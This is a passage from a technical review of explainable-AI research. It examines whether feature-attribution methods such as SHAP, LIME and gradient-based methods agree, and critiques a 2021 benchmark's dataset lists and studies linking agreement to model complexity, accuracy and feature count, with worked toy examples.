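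They mainly compared eXirt with each of the older tools. In cluster C0, the highest median correlations were 0.44 with Skater and 0.38 with SHAP, each for one kind of model. In C3, the highest was 0.29, with SHAP. In C1 and C2, most correlations were below 0.2, which they classed as very weak. They concluded that the models of C1 and C2 "can be considered as the most difficult to explain", because the methods generally gave different explanations for them.

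Low correlations with eXirt are poor evidence for that conclusion. If SHAP and Dalex both have a correlation of zero with eXirt, their correlation with each other can still be anything from −1 to 1. The older tools might have agreed perfectly on every model in C1, with eXirt the only exception. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues also note that the spread of the correlations differs from tool to tool, and infer that the older tools disagree among themselves. The difference in spread does show that the older rankings are not identical, but not how far apart they are. The correlations among the older tools, which bear directly on the question, are in the supplementary material.

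### Lists that contradict each other

The 2021 benchmark and its sequel both list the datasets in each group, so their classifications can be compared. The table shows how many datasets have each combination of 2021 label and later cluster.

| Label in 2021 | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Complex | 7 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 21 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
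| Total | 7 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 41 |

The sequel calls C1 and C2 the two hardest clusters. Of the 14 datasets in C1, 13 are on the 2021 list of simple ones. The exception is churn, a dataset about customers who leave a telephone company. C2 consists of the three datasets that the benchmark left out. All seven datasets in C0, where eXirt and the older tools agreed most, are on the 2021 list of complex ones.

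The 2021 lists also conflict with the benchmark's own description of its clusters. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the complex cluster as having many features, but their list of complex datasets includes banknote authentication, with four features, and haberman, a dataset about survival after breast-cancer surgery, with three. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Haberman's Survival* (1999) lists those three inputs. MaRDI portal's *haberman* (2014), a copy of the OpenML record, gives four features, which includes the outcome to be predicted. The "simple" list includes spambase with 57 features, sonar with 60 and an ozone dataset with 72. Without the outcome, the median is 37 features for the "simple" datasets and 8 for the "complex" ones.

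The two papers' written descriptions do match. The benchmark's complex cluster and the sequel's C1 both have many features, mostly numeric, and one dominant class. The sequel's list of C1 datasets fits that description, but the benchmark's list of complex datasets doesn't. Swapping the headings of the benchmark's two lists would resolve this conflict but create another, because the list now headed complex has 21 datasets, the number the benchmark reports for that cluster. The sequel cites the benchmark but neither corrects its lists nor comments on the difference.

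For unrelated rankings, rho has a standard deviation of 0.38 with 8 features, the typical number for datasets on the "complex" list, and 0.17 with 37, the typical number for those on the "simple" list. Half of all such correlations would therefore fall within about 0.25 of zero for a typical "complex" dataset and within about 0.11 for a typical "simple" one. But the benchmark found narrow bands of low correlations in its complex cluster and wide scatter, with strong negative values, in its simple one. One would expect this pattern if the complex cluster contained the datasets with many features.

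Haberman is an extreme case because it has only three features. Without ties, two rankings of three features can only have a rho of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so no pair of tools could have had a negligible correlation on it. This evidence is indirect, because one odd dataset can go unnoticed among 21, and strong negative correlations can have other causes, such as a tool that lists the least important feature first. The correlations for each named dataset would settle the question.

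If the description of the clusters is right and the lists are wrong, both studies found low agreement on datasets with many features and a dominant class. If the lists are right, the tools disagreed mainly on small datasets with few features, and complexity does not explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves this conflict, the 2021 lists are not a reliable basis for choosing "simple" or "complex" test cases.

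### Disagreement as a measure of difficulty

Even if the lists were correct, they would not show that the models listed as complex are hard to explain, because neither study measured difficulty separately from agreement. Neither tested whether people could use the explanations to predict what the model would do, or how well a small set of rules could imitate it. In the benchmark, "complex" first describes the properties of the dataset and is then applied to the explanations because the correlations are low. In the sequel, the stated reason for calling the models difficult to explain is that the methods disagree, so the phrase means only that they disagree.

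The maximum depth of the trees was a more direct measure of the models' complexity. When Ribeiro and colleagues tuned their models, the procedure chose a maximum depth of either 1 or 10. A tree of depth 1 splits on a single feature, so an ensemble of such trees adds up a separate effect for each feature (with boosting, this holds before the total becomes a probability). Trees of depth 10 can combine up to ten features along a single path. The benchmark could therefore have contained both models with no interactions and models with many. Grouping the results by the chosen depth would have tested whether simpler models produce more agreement, but Ribeiro and colleagues grouped them by dataset.

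Three of the datasets on the "complex" list, the monks problems, show how far the label can be from what a person finds hard. Researchers built these artificial datasets from short logical rules. In the first, a case is positive if two particular features have the same value or if a third feature has one particular value. The rule fits in a sentence, but no ranking of the features could convey it, because the first two matter only in combination. A forest trained on the data may be far more complicated than the rule. But if the tools disagreed about such a model, it could be because a ranking is the wrong way to explain it.

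Rankings can correlate weakly and still agree on which features matter most. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues show all seven rankings for each of two models, which they chose because the rankings matched relatively well. Every method places the loan's duration and the status of the applicant's current account near the top for the credit-risk model, and blood glucose and body mass index near the top for the diabetes model. The two models are not typical, given how they were chosen, but both datasets are on the 2021 list of complex ones.

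### Feature count and other differences between the clusters

Ribeiro and colleagues deny that the number of features explains their correlations. They coloured each point in their plots by the number of features in the dataset and saw no pattern, but they judged this by eye and ran no statistical test. Feature count could also still explain the difference between the clusters, since the clusters differ greatly in feature count.

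In the sequel, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues acknowledge that the large number of features in C1 directly affects the correlations, which they attribute to the greater number of possible orders. That can't be the whole reason, since unrelated rankings have an average rho of zero however long they are. A more likely cause is the features that a model barely uses. As the previous section showed, the random order of such features lowers rho even when two methods agree on everything the model relies on. A model trained on 72 features could therefore look "complex" because it barely uses most of them, even though that should make it easier to explain.

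The clusters also differ in class balance. In C1, accuracy was above about 0.8 for all four kinds of model, but precision and recall ranged from about 0.99 down to zero. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of positive cases it finds. Some of these models had therefore learned to predict the larger class almost every time. Shuffling a column hardly changes the accuracy of such a model, so its permutation scores are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. Low agreement would then reflect how little the model had learned.

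The benchmark can't show whether size, balance or type of feature matters, because it has only two clusters and they differ in all three. The three datasets dropped from the benchmark might have helped, because they consist mostly of binary and other non-numeric features.

### What the six tools have in common

Both the similarities and the differences among the tools affect the correlations. The sequel's table of methods lists five of the six older tools (CIU, Dalex, Eli5, Lofo and SHAP) under feature permutation. That heading fits Eli5 but is too broad for Lofo and TreeSHAP, which don't shuffle columns.

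It is less clear what Dalex calculated. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as inverting a feature's values and retraining the model, but the Dalex library's standard importance function shuffles a column and records the loss of performance without retraining. If the benchmark used that function, Dalex and Eli5 calculated almost the same quantity, and a high correlation between them would be weak evidence about the model. A low correlation would be more informative. The likely cause would be noise in the shuffling, and it could hardly be that the model has several valid explanations, because both tools would have been estimating the same one.

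Other pairs combine a performance-based tool (Dalex, Eli5 or Lofo) with a prediction-based one (SHAP, Skater or CIU). Ribeiro Filho and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, reserving "importance" for performance-based scores and "relevance" for prediction-based ones. If a model relies heavily on a feature that doesn't help it predict correctly, SHAP should rank that feature high and Eli5 should rank it low, and both rankings would be right. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues consider the comparison fair because every tool is meant to explain the same model, but that doesn't mean the rankings should match.

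Repeating the benchmark with current software would be difficult. Skater is now closed-source, and CIU's updated library apparently no longer produces rankings. *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (Ribeiro, Cardoso and colleagues, 2024), a later test of stability, left out CIU for that reason.

### Later studies of dataset properties

Julio Corona and colleagues designed two projects that address the benchmark's question more directly. *From Black Box to Transparency* (Corona, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) provides code for studying how consistent explanation methods are and how much computing they require. The second, *Understanding the Influence of Data Characteristics on Explainable AI* (summarized on Ecosyste.ms under *data_impact_on_xai*), covers 13 kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and relates dataset characteristics to agreement and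 computing requirements. The public descriptions of the two projects contain no findings.

Synthetic data lets researchers change one property while holding the others fixed. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) built 24 small datasets with two features each. In half of them, the label follows the XOR rule: it is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither feature is useful without the other. In the other half, the label is the opposite of the first feature, and the second is irrelevant. They combined each rule with four levels of correlation between the features and three levels of noise, ranging from no labels flipped to half of them flipped. They compared six local attribution methods on decision trees: three versions of SHAP, LIME, another method based on simple local models, and Tree Interpreter, which adds up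 the changes in the prediction along a path through the tree.

These results give some support to the idea that interactions reduce agreement. For all six methods, the average distance from the other methods' scores was larger under the XOR rule than under the simpler one. It was 0.21 under XOR and 0.14 under the simpler rule for one version of SHAP, and 0.28 and 0.17 for LIME. However, the models had only two features and trees at most two levels deep. The evidence also concerns the sizes of the scores rather than their ranking, and two features can be ranked in only two ways.

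Ayad and colleagues also found that the same dataset property affects methods differently. Noise disturbed Tree Interpreter the most and the methods based on local models the least, but the local-model methods gave too much importance to the irrelevant feature. Under the XOR rule, correlation between the features raised SHAP's score for the second feature and made it less stable. The three versions of SHAP gave very similar explanations throughout, which they attribute to the versions' shared way of assigning importance. A dataset can therefore produce high agreement among one set of methods and low agreement among another, so "simple to explain" is a doubtful label for the dataset or for the model trained on it.

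The number of features also affects agreement in the tests on real data. On an income dataset, most of the methods shared nine of their ten most important features, but any two top-ten lists drawn from the dataset's 11 features must share at least nine. On a credit dataset with 23 features, LIME shared six of its top ten with the versions of SHAP, somewhat more than the roughly four that unrelated rankings would share.

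In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) used regressions on simulated datasets to separate the effects of the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of nonlinear terms and interactions in the rule that generates the outcome. (This is not the team behind the staff-turnover example.) For each dataset, they gathered models of nearly equal accuracy and measured how far the models agreed in their predictions and in their attributions.

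Complexity reduced agreement in the predictions. Each additional interaction went with a fall of 16.9%, and each additional nonlinear term with a fall of 12.4%. But only the correlation between features had a statistically significant effect on agreement in the attributions, and that effect was negative but small. The number of features, nonlinearity and interactions had no consistent effect on it.

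This is cross-model agreement, the similarity of one method's attributions for different models. The 2021 benchmark compared different methods on the same model, so the regressions don't refute it. They do count against its reasoning that complex data leave room for many rankings. If that were true, equally accurate models trained on data with more interactions should also differ more in their attributions, and in these simulations they did not.

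*XAI-Arena* (2026) relates dataset properties to a judgement of explanations that doesn't depend on agreement among attribution methods. Language models rated explanations from 1 to 7 for datasets that varied in feature count, sample size and linearity. Explanations for nonlinear datasets received slightly higher ratings for most combinations of feature count and sample size, although they should have received lower ones if nonlinear data made models harder to explain. Linearity and feature count both had statistically significant effects, but the differences in ratings were modest. The ratings measure how good an explanation looks to a language model, which may not match how useful it is to a person or how well it describes the model being explained.

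## Whether agreement follows model complexity and accuracy

The 2021 benchmark grouped its results by dataset, so it could not show whether simpler models produce more agreement. Other researchers have compared models directly, and some of them expect agreement to fall as models become more complex. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, for instance, write that attribution methods may disagree where a model's decision boundary is non-linear, its features interact, or data are scarce. Others expect agreement to rise as models become more accurate. The two predictions can conflict because the more complex of two models is often the more accurate.

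### Logistic regression against a neural network

Krishna and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) compared six local attribution methods on four datasets, two of them tabular. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a commercial program had scored for their risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each of these two datasets, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees.

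The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly noisy copies of the input.

On both tables and on every measure, Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was either similar for the two models or stronger for the neural network than for the logistic regression. They suggest that disagreement may increase with complexity. A complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, as LIME tries to do, and its features' contributions are harder to separate. Each method is therefore more likely to be wrong, and different methods are likely to be wrong in different ways.

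The evidence for this trend is thin, as the set-up shows.

| Model | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on German Credit | Pairs of methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.65 | 15 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.64 | 15 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1 |

Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them. The two ensembles showed similar levels of disagreement, so the trend depends on one network and one logistic regression per table.

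The network was also slightly less accurate than the logistic regression on both datasets, so these results can't separate complexity from accuracy. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a rule that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time, more often than either model. With 20 inputs, the network has about 11,000 weights, but it learned from only 800 rows. It may therefore have fitted a good deal of noise, and the attribution methods may have disagreed about that noise.

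Much of the disagreement was present even in logistic regression, the simplest model, because the methods rank its features by different quantities. If $w$ is the list of weights and $p$ the predicted probability, the gradient of $p$ at any input is $p(1-p)\,w$. The plain gradient therefore ranks the features by $|w_j|$, and so does SmoothGrad, because it averages multiples of $w$. Gradient times input ranks them by $|w_jx_j|$, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. These two rankings can differ a great deal, as they did for the rent formula. On every tabular model they could test, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but agreement across these two groups was consistently weaker.

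Decision trees with at most two levels are just as easy to read, but the six methods that Ayad and colleagues applied to them also gave different scores.

### The number of features

Krishna and colleagues measured stronger disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS in some comparisons, such as those using rank agreement and signed rank agreement. They suggest that German Credit's larger number of features is one possible reason. Average rank agreement between unrelated rankings falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20, so these measures would tend to fall as features are added, even if the methods' explanations were no less similar.

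In an appendix, they tested the idea on neural networks for two more tables, one of forest cover with 54 features and one of gas-sensor readings with 128. This time they used Spearman's rho and pairwise rank agreement, whose averages for unrelated rankings don't depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower correlations with the other methods on the gas data. Sampling noise may be part of the cause, because both methods estimate their scores from randomly altered inputs, and a fixed number of samples gives a rougher estimate when there are more features.

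The size of this noise varies. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples for COMPAS and German Credit until the explanations stopped changing much. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs on an unchanged model with different random seeds. Replacing the exact values of one feature with a few broad ranges changed the rankings less than changing the seed did. If two models' agreement scores differ by a few hundredths, the difference could come from the random seed, at least when one of the methods is LIME.

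### A small and a large text model

Jukić and colleagues compared two text classifiers that differ far more in size. One is a BiLSTM, a network with 1.7 million parameters that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The other is DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters that had already been trained on a large body of text. Both performed four tasks: telling subjective from objective sentences (SUBJ), judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST) and of whole reviews (IMDB), and telling questions about people from questions about things (TREC).

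Jukić and colleagues explained every test prediction with four methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. DeepLIFT passes the difference between an input and a reference back through the network, layer by layer. Deep-SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT, and Grad-SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients; both approximate Shapley values. The researchers left out LIME because it would have taken too long. They averaged each result over five training runs.

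In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the BiLSTM and the second for DistilBERT. F1 combines precision and recall into one score. The column without Deep-SHAP is calculated from the published correlations between pairs of methods.

| Task | F1 | Kendall's tau | Kendall's tau without Deep-SHAP | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 |
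| SST | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| TREC | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.37 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.35 |
| IMDB | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.18 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.36 |

Agreement was much lower for DistilBERT than for the BiLSTM on all four tasks, although DistilBERT was more accurate on three of them. This is better evidence for an effect of complexity than the comparison on COMPAS and German Credit. But part of the gap comes from the choice of methods. On the BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave the same scores, with a correlation of 1.00, so the average counts one explanation twice. Without Deep-SHAP the gap narrows, and on TREC it is fairly small. The models also differ in more than size. DistilBERT has a different architecture, was pretrained, and splits rare words into pieces.

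Pearson correlation was higher than Kendall's tau in almost every comparison. Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that Pearson correlation estimates agreement better, but a higher figure alone isn't evidence of a better measure. The choice of measure makes little difference to the comparison of the two models, since agreement is lower for DistilBERT on both measures.

### Inferring complexity from disagreement

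Some researchers already use disagreement to diagnose complexity. *NIMO* (2025) introduces a model that combines a linear formula with a neural network, and compares it with several others on two small datasets. It ranks each model's features by their marginal effects, or how much the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly. The models gave similar rankings on data about diabetes patients but inconsistent ones on data about Boston house prices. *NIMO* takes the inconsistency as a sign that non-linear interactions are important in the housing data.

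The models also predicted about equally well on the diabetes data, which is some separate evidence that the data is simple. The inference about the Boston data is weaker because it relies on cross-model agreement, and models can differ for reasons other than interactions, such as strongly correlated features that can substitute for one another. *NIMO* makes only one comparison between methods on the same model. SHAP and the marginal effects ranked the features identically on the diabetes data and almost identically on the Boston data, so cross-method agreement fell only slightly on the supposedly complex dataset.

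### One model with correlations of 0.90 and 0.001

For photographs, Krishna and colleagues used a single model, ResNet-18, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and explained its predictions for 1,449 images. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole hand-outlined regions of each picture, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels.

On ResNet-18, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. If agreement measured how easy a model is to explain, ResNet-18 would be very easy to explain according to the first result and nearly impossible according to the second.

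The two results differ in both the methods and the units, so they can't show which difference matters more. An image contains only a few outlined regions, and often one of them is the object that the network has to classify, so two methods can easily agree that, for example, a dog matters more than the lawn. A typical input to ResNet-18 has about 50,000 pixels, many of which have tiny scores in no stable order. Adding up the gradient scores within each region and then correlating the totals would separate the effect of the methods from that of the units. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same units before drawing conclusions from a disagreement.

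Agreement can depend heavily on which methods are compared, even when the units are the same. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) explains models that predict cognitive ability from brain scans. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had a correlation of at least 0.96 for every selected model, but for one of these models the correlation between integrated gradients and the plain gradient was −0.35. The paper treats the high correlation as consistency between two related methods, not as proof that the explanation is right.

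*Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues, 2022) varied the model as well as the method. The researchers trained one BiLSTM for each of five online courses to predict which students would pass. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as the number of videos watched, so a ten-week course had 420 inputs per student. They chose 100 students per course, half of whom had passed, and explained each prediction with five methods. Three were LIME, KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP, the last two of which estimate Shapley values. The other two, DiCE and CEM, derive their scores from altered versions of a student's record. DiCE searches for small changes that would reverse the prediction, and CEM searches for features that must be absent for the prediction to stay the same.

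Swamy and colleagues then mapped the scores so that similar explanations lie close together. The points clustered by method rather than by course. Those for the two SHAP methods nearly overlapped, those for DiCE were nearby, and those for LIME were far away. Rank correlations and a measure of distance between the scores gave similar results. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the choice of method influences the scores much more than the model and data do.

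How much more depends on how different the courses are. All five models had the same architecture and the same kinds of input, and two of the courses were versions of the same class. LIME also gave high scores to a few features, while the SHAP methods spread theirs widely. This difference could separate the methods on the map even if they agreed about the leading features, and Swamy and colleagues did find some agreement about those. In the first course they examined, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 distinct features, compared with 25 if none had overlapped.

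Methods for language models show a similar pattern. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* reports that methods for scoring training examples cluster by whether they use gradients, internal representations of texts, or shared words. The clusters remained similar when the researchers changed the language model or the dataset. The correlation between two methods may therefore depend more on which two an analyst picked than on the model.

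Rankings of models can also change with the method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues this about stability, citing work on medical images by Arun and colleagues. In that work, a method called XRAI gave the most repeatable results on one network, InceptionV3, but performed differently on another, DenseNet-121. Calling either network more stable without naming the method would be misleading.

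### Accuracy during training

The most direct evidence that accuracy increases agreement comes from education research. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024) trained two small neural networks to predict whether students would succeed. The first dataset came from an online learning system and had 12 features and 269 students with low or high grades, after the researchers removed those with medium grades from the original 480. The second came from a programming course at a Brazilian university and had 16 features and 132 students.

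They saved copies of each network at intermediate points during training. They measured each copy's accuracy on the test students by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen successful student higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also explained each test prediction with nine methods and averaged four measures of agreement (feature, rank, sign and signed rank). They then calculated Spearman's rho between AUC and agreement across the saved copies.

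Here, rho compares the list of AUCs with the list of agreement values for successive copies of one network, whereas in earlier sections it compared two methods' scores for the features.

Silva and colleagues repeated the calculation for every measure and every $k$ from 1 to the number of features. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in 87.5% of cases for the programming course and in 79% for the other dataset. They conclude that better models produce explanations that agree more, and advise practitioners to prefer models with an AUC above 0.8.

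The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 87.5% is 56 of 64 cases (16 features times four measures), and the 79% is 38 of 48 cases (12 features times four measures). But all 64 cases use the same copies of one network and the same AUC values, and the four measures overlap heavily. The 112 cases therefore come from two training runs and are not separate tests.

Copies from one run aren't independent either, since each develops from the one before. If AUC and agreement both rise steadily during training, rho will be close to 1, whether or not they are related. A child's height and vocabulary would show the same correlation over the years. AUC and agreement might both rise simply because the network starts with random weights. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) gives an idea of how similar such copies can be. It scored eight attribution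 methods on copies of an image classifier saved during training, and the order of the methods hardly changed from one copy to the next.

The test sets were also tiny. Silva and colleagues held out 15% of the data, about 40 students in one dataset and 20 in the other. The best network for the programming course had an AUC of 0.85. With ten students in each outcome class, the standard error would be about 0.09, so the true AUC could easily be above or below the recommended threshold of 0.8.

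Six of the nine methods use gradients, so 15 of the 36 possible pairs consist of two gradient methods. If training made these methods agree more for a reason specific to gradients, average agreement would rise even if LIME and KernelSHAP disagreed as much as before. Separate results for the gradient pairs and the other pairs would show whether this happened.

The study supports a warning against explaining a network that has barely learned anything. To show that accuracy itself matters, researchers would need to train many networks separately to completion and count each network once.

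### Accuracy across separately trained models

The available comparisons of separately trained models give little sign that accuracy increases agreement. Of the five course models in Swamy and colleagues' study, the one for a course on microcontrollers was the least accurate, at 89.5%, while the others ranged from 97.7% to 99.3%. It was also the model on which all the methods except LIME correlated strongly. Five models are too few to establish that accuracy reduces agreement, but the pattern is the opposite of what Silva and colleagues would predict.

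Krishna and colleagues also trained a network to sort news items into four topics. Its accuracy was 91%, far higher than that of any of their models for COMPAS or German Credit, yet the methods disagreed more about it. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same place in both rankings. This is weak evidence about whether agreement follows accuracy, because texts differ from tables in many other ways. For example, with about 44 words per item, unrelated rankings would have a rank agreement of only 0.02.

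Jukić and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment, because they retrained their two text classifiers with an added penalty and left the architecture and data unchanged. In both networks, each word's internal vector also reflects the words around it. One penalty, called tying, keeps this vector close to the word's input vector. The other, conicity, stops the vectors in a sentence from all pointing the same way. For each task, they chose the strongest penalty that lowered F1 by no more than three points on a separate set of examples.

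Agreement can double without any gain in accuracy. Tying increased agreement in all eight combinations of model and task. For DistilBERT on SST, it raised the average tau from 0.15 to 0.33, while F1 went from 0.83 to 0.82. Conicity produced the largest change, raising the BiLSTM's average tau on TREC from 0.37 to 0.77 while its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.86.

The effect of conicity was less consistent, and sometimes its direction depended on the measure. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, it raised tau from 0.47 to 0.52 but lowered Pearson correlation from 0.72 to 0.64. On SUBJ, it lowered tau and raised Pearson correlation.

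This experiment partly supports the complexity view, if complexity means how much a model mixes features and not how many parameters it has. Tying does not change the network's size but discourages it from blending each word with its neighbours, so its predictions should be easier to divide into separate contributions. However, Jukić and colleagues did not measure interactions in the models' predictions, so the link remains a hypothesis.

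High accuracy doesn't ensure that different models have the same explanation either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP rankings for pairs of models trained on the same tasks. Across more than 93,000 comparisons, the mean rank correlation (rho) was 0.68 when both models were tree-based and 0.42 when one was a tree ensemble and the other a linear model. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that the explanations of well-performing models became more similar as the amount of training data grew, but that better performance did not always come with greater agreement. Both papers measure agreement between models, so they are only indirect evidence about whether several methods agree on one model.

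### Cases that are easy to learn

Jukić and colleagues found that methods agreed least, or nearly least, on the sentences that a model learned easily, where one would expect them to agree most. They trained each model for five rounds and checked after each round which sentences it classified correctly. They called a sentence easy if the model was right all five times, ambiguous if it was right two or three times, and hard if it was never right. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between methods for each group, without the added penalties.

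| Task | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Agreement was highest for the ambiguous sentences on all four tasks. It was lowest for the easy sentences on three tasks, and on TREC it was nearly equal for the easy and hard sentences. Jukić and colleagues don't name the model behind these figures, but the figures are consistent with DistilBERT's averages over all sentences, which were between 0.28 and 0.36. The BiLSTM's averages were about twice as high. Tying raised agreement in every group, but the ambiguous sentences still had the highest agreement.

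Their explanation is that an easy sentence often contains several pieces of evidence for the same answer. If a review calls a film brilliant, moving and unforgettable, removing any one of these words would not change the verdict. Small changes to the input hardly affect the prediction, so the gradients are small and give the methods little information. An ambiguous sentence lies near the boundary between the two answers, where a small change can alter the result and the decisive words stand out. Consistent with this explanation, the more confident a model was about a sentence, the smaller the gradient tended to be, with a correlation of −0.39. The explanation still needs a direct test, such as adding redundant evidence to a sentence and checking whether agreement falls.

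These results are compatible with those of Silva and colleagues, who compared whole models at different stages rather than different cases within one model. Agreement could rise as a network trains and still be lower for the cases it handles best. But together the two studies make it hard to interpret a low correlation for a single prediction, because the case may be confusing or it may be so clear that several different explanations would be adequate.

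### Size and accuracy in language models

Few studies have varied the size of a language model while holding everything else constant. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) came close. It tested four versions of DeBERTaV3 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The versions ranged from 22 million to 304 million parameters, and even the largest was small for 2024. The study used only LIME, so its results concern the quality of one method's explanations, not agreement between methods.

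They explained 100 examples from each of three datasets and measured explanation quality in two ways. The first, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the words that LIME ranks highest, averaged over removals of 10%, 30% and 50% of the words. The second is the overlap between LIME's top words and the words people had highlighted as important. Only two of the datasets include these highlights. On the everyday-knowledge questions, comprehensiveness rose from 0.30 for the smallest model to 0.39 for the largest, and accuracy rose from 33% to 38%, but the overlap with human highlights stayed at 0.23.

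The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets, so there was no sign that LIME became less faithful as the models grew. Heyen and colleagues are cautious about this result because removing words can leave a prediction unchanged for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For instance, two unrelated sentences usually remain unrelated after losing a few words.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports that more accurate language models receive more faithful attributions, with correlations of about 0.80 between published accuracy and two measures of attribution quality. It compared only three models, all released by 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1. Two unrelated quantities measured on three models would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 40% of the time.

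*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two techniques that score a language model's internal components instead of the words in its input. The average Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 across tasks in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.13 to 0.42 in models of the Gemma-2 family. The families differ in design and training data as well as in size, so the gap can't be attributed to complexity. Even in the Llama models, where the scores agreed more, the sets of components selected as important for a task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.15 to 0.45.

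## Why methods agree or disagree

In the previous section's experiments, agreement often depended more on which methods the researchers compared than on the model. Krishna and colleagues left the reasons for disagreement to future work. Small invented models are useful for studying these reasons because a reader can calculate every score exactly. If two methods rank the features of such a model differently, the cause is how the methods define importance, not sampling noise or poor training.

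### Opposite rankings of a linear model

For the model $g=3a+2b+c$ and the input $a=0.1$, $b=0.5$, $c=2$, the gradients are 3, 2 and 1. SHAP with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which gives 0.3, 1 and 2. The gradient ranks the features $a$, $b$, $c$ and SHAP ranks them in the reverse order, so Spearman's rho between the two rankings is −1.

Both rankings are right, as in the rent example, because $a$ has the largest effect per unit and $c$ contributes 2 of the 3.3 in the prediction.

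This can also happen with more features. If 72 features have weights of 72, 71, 70 and so on down to 1, and their values make weight times value equal 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 72, then ranking the features by weight gives the exact reverse of ranking them by weight times value, even though the model is still a weighted sum.

Even a change of units can alter how closely the methods agree. If the analyst records $a$ in hundredths of its old unit, its value becomes 10 and its weight 0.03. The predictions and the SHAP scores stay the same, but the gradient ranking becomes $b$, $c$, $a$, and rho rises from −1 to 0.5.

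Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give 0.3, 1 and 2. An analyst who compared either of them with SHAP would report perfect agreement on the same prediction. Changing the baseline can also reorder SHAP's scores. With the baseline (1.1, 0.5, 1.5), the scores are −3, 0 and 0.5, which ranks $a$ first and $b$ last by absolute value.

### Opposite global rankings of an additive model

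Suppose a model predicts exactly how many days patients will stay in hospital by adding two independent effects. A complication, which 1% of patients have, adds 10 days. The effect of illness severity is normally distributed across patients, with a standard deviation of half a day.

The complication contributes 0.1 days to the average prediction. Its SHAP score is therefore 9.9 for the 1% of patients who have it and −0.1 for everyone else, and its mean absolute score is 0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.20. Severity has a mean absolute score of 0.40, so SHAP ranks it first.

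Permutation importance under squared error ranks the complication first. Shuffling its column gives 1.98% of patients the wrong status. The prediction for each of these patients is then off by 10 days, or 100 when squared, so the mean squared error rises by 1.98. Shuffling severity raises it by 0.50, which is twice the variance of severity's effect.

| Score | Complication | Severity |
|---|---|---|
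| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance, absolute error | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 1.98 | 0.50 |
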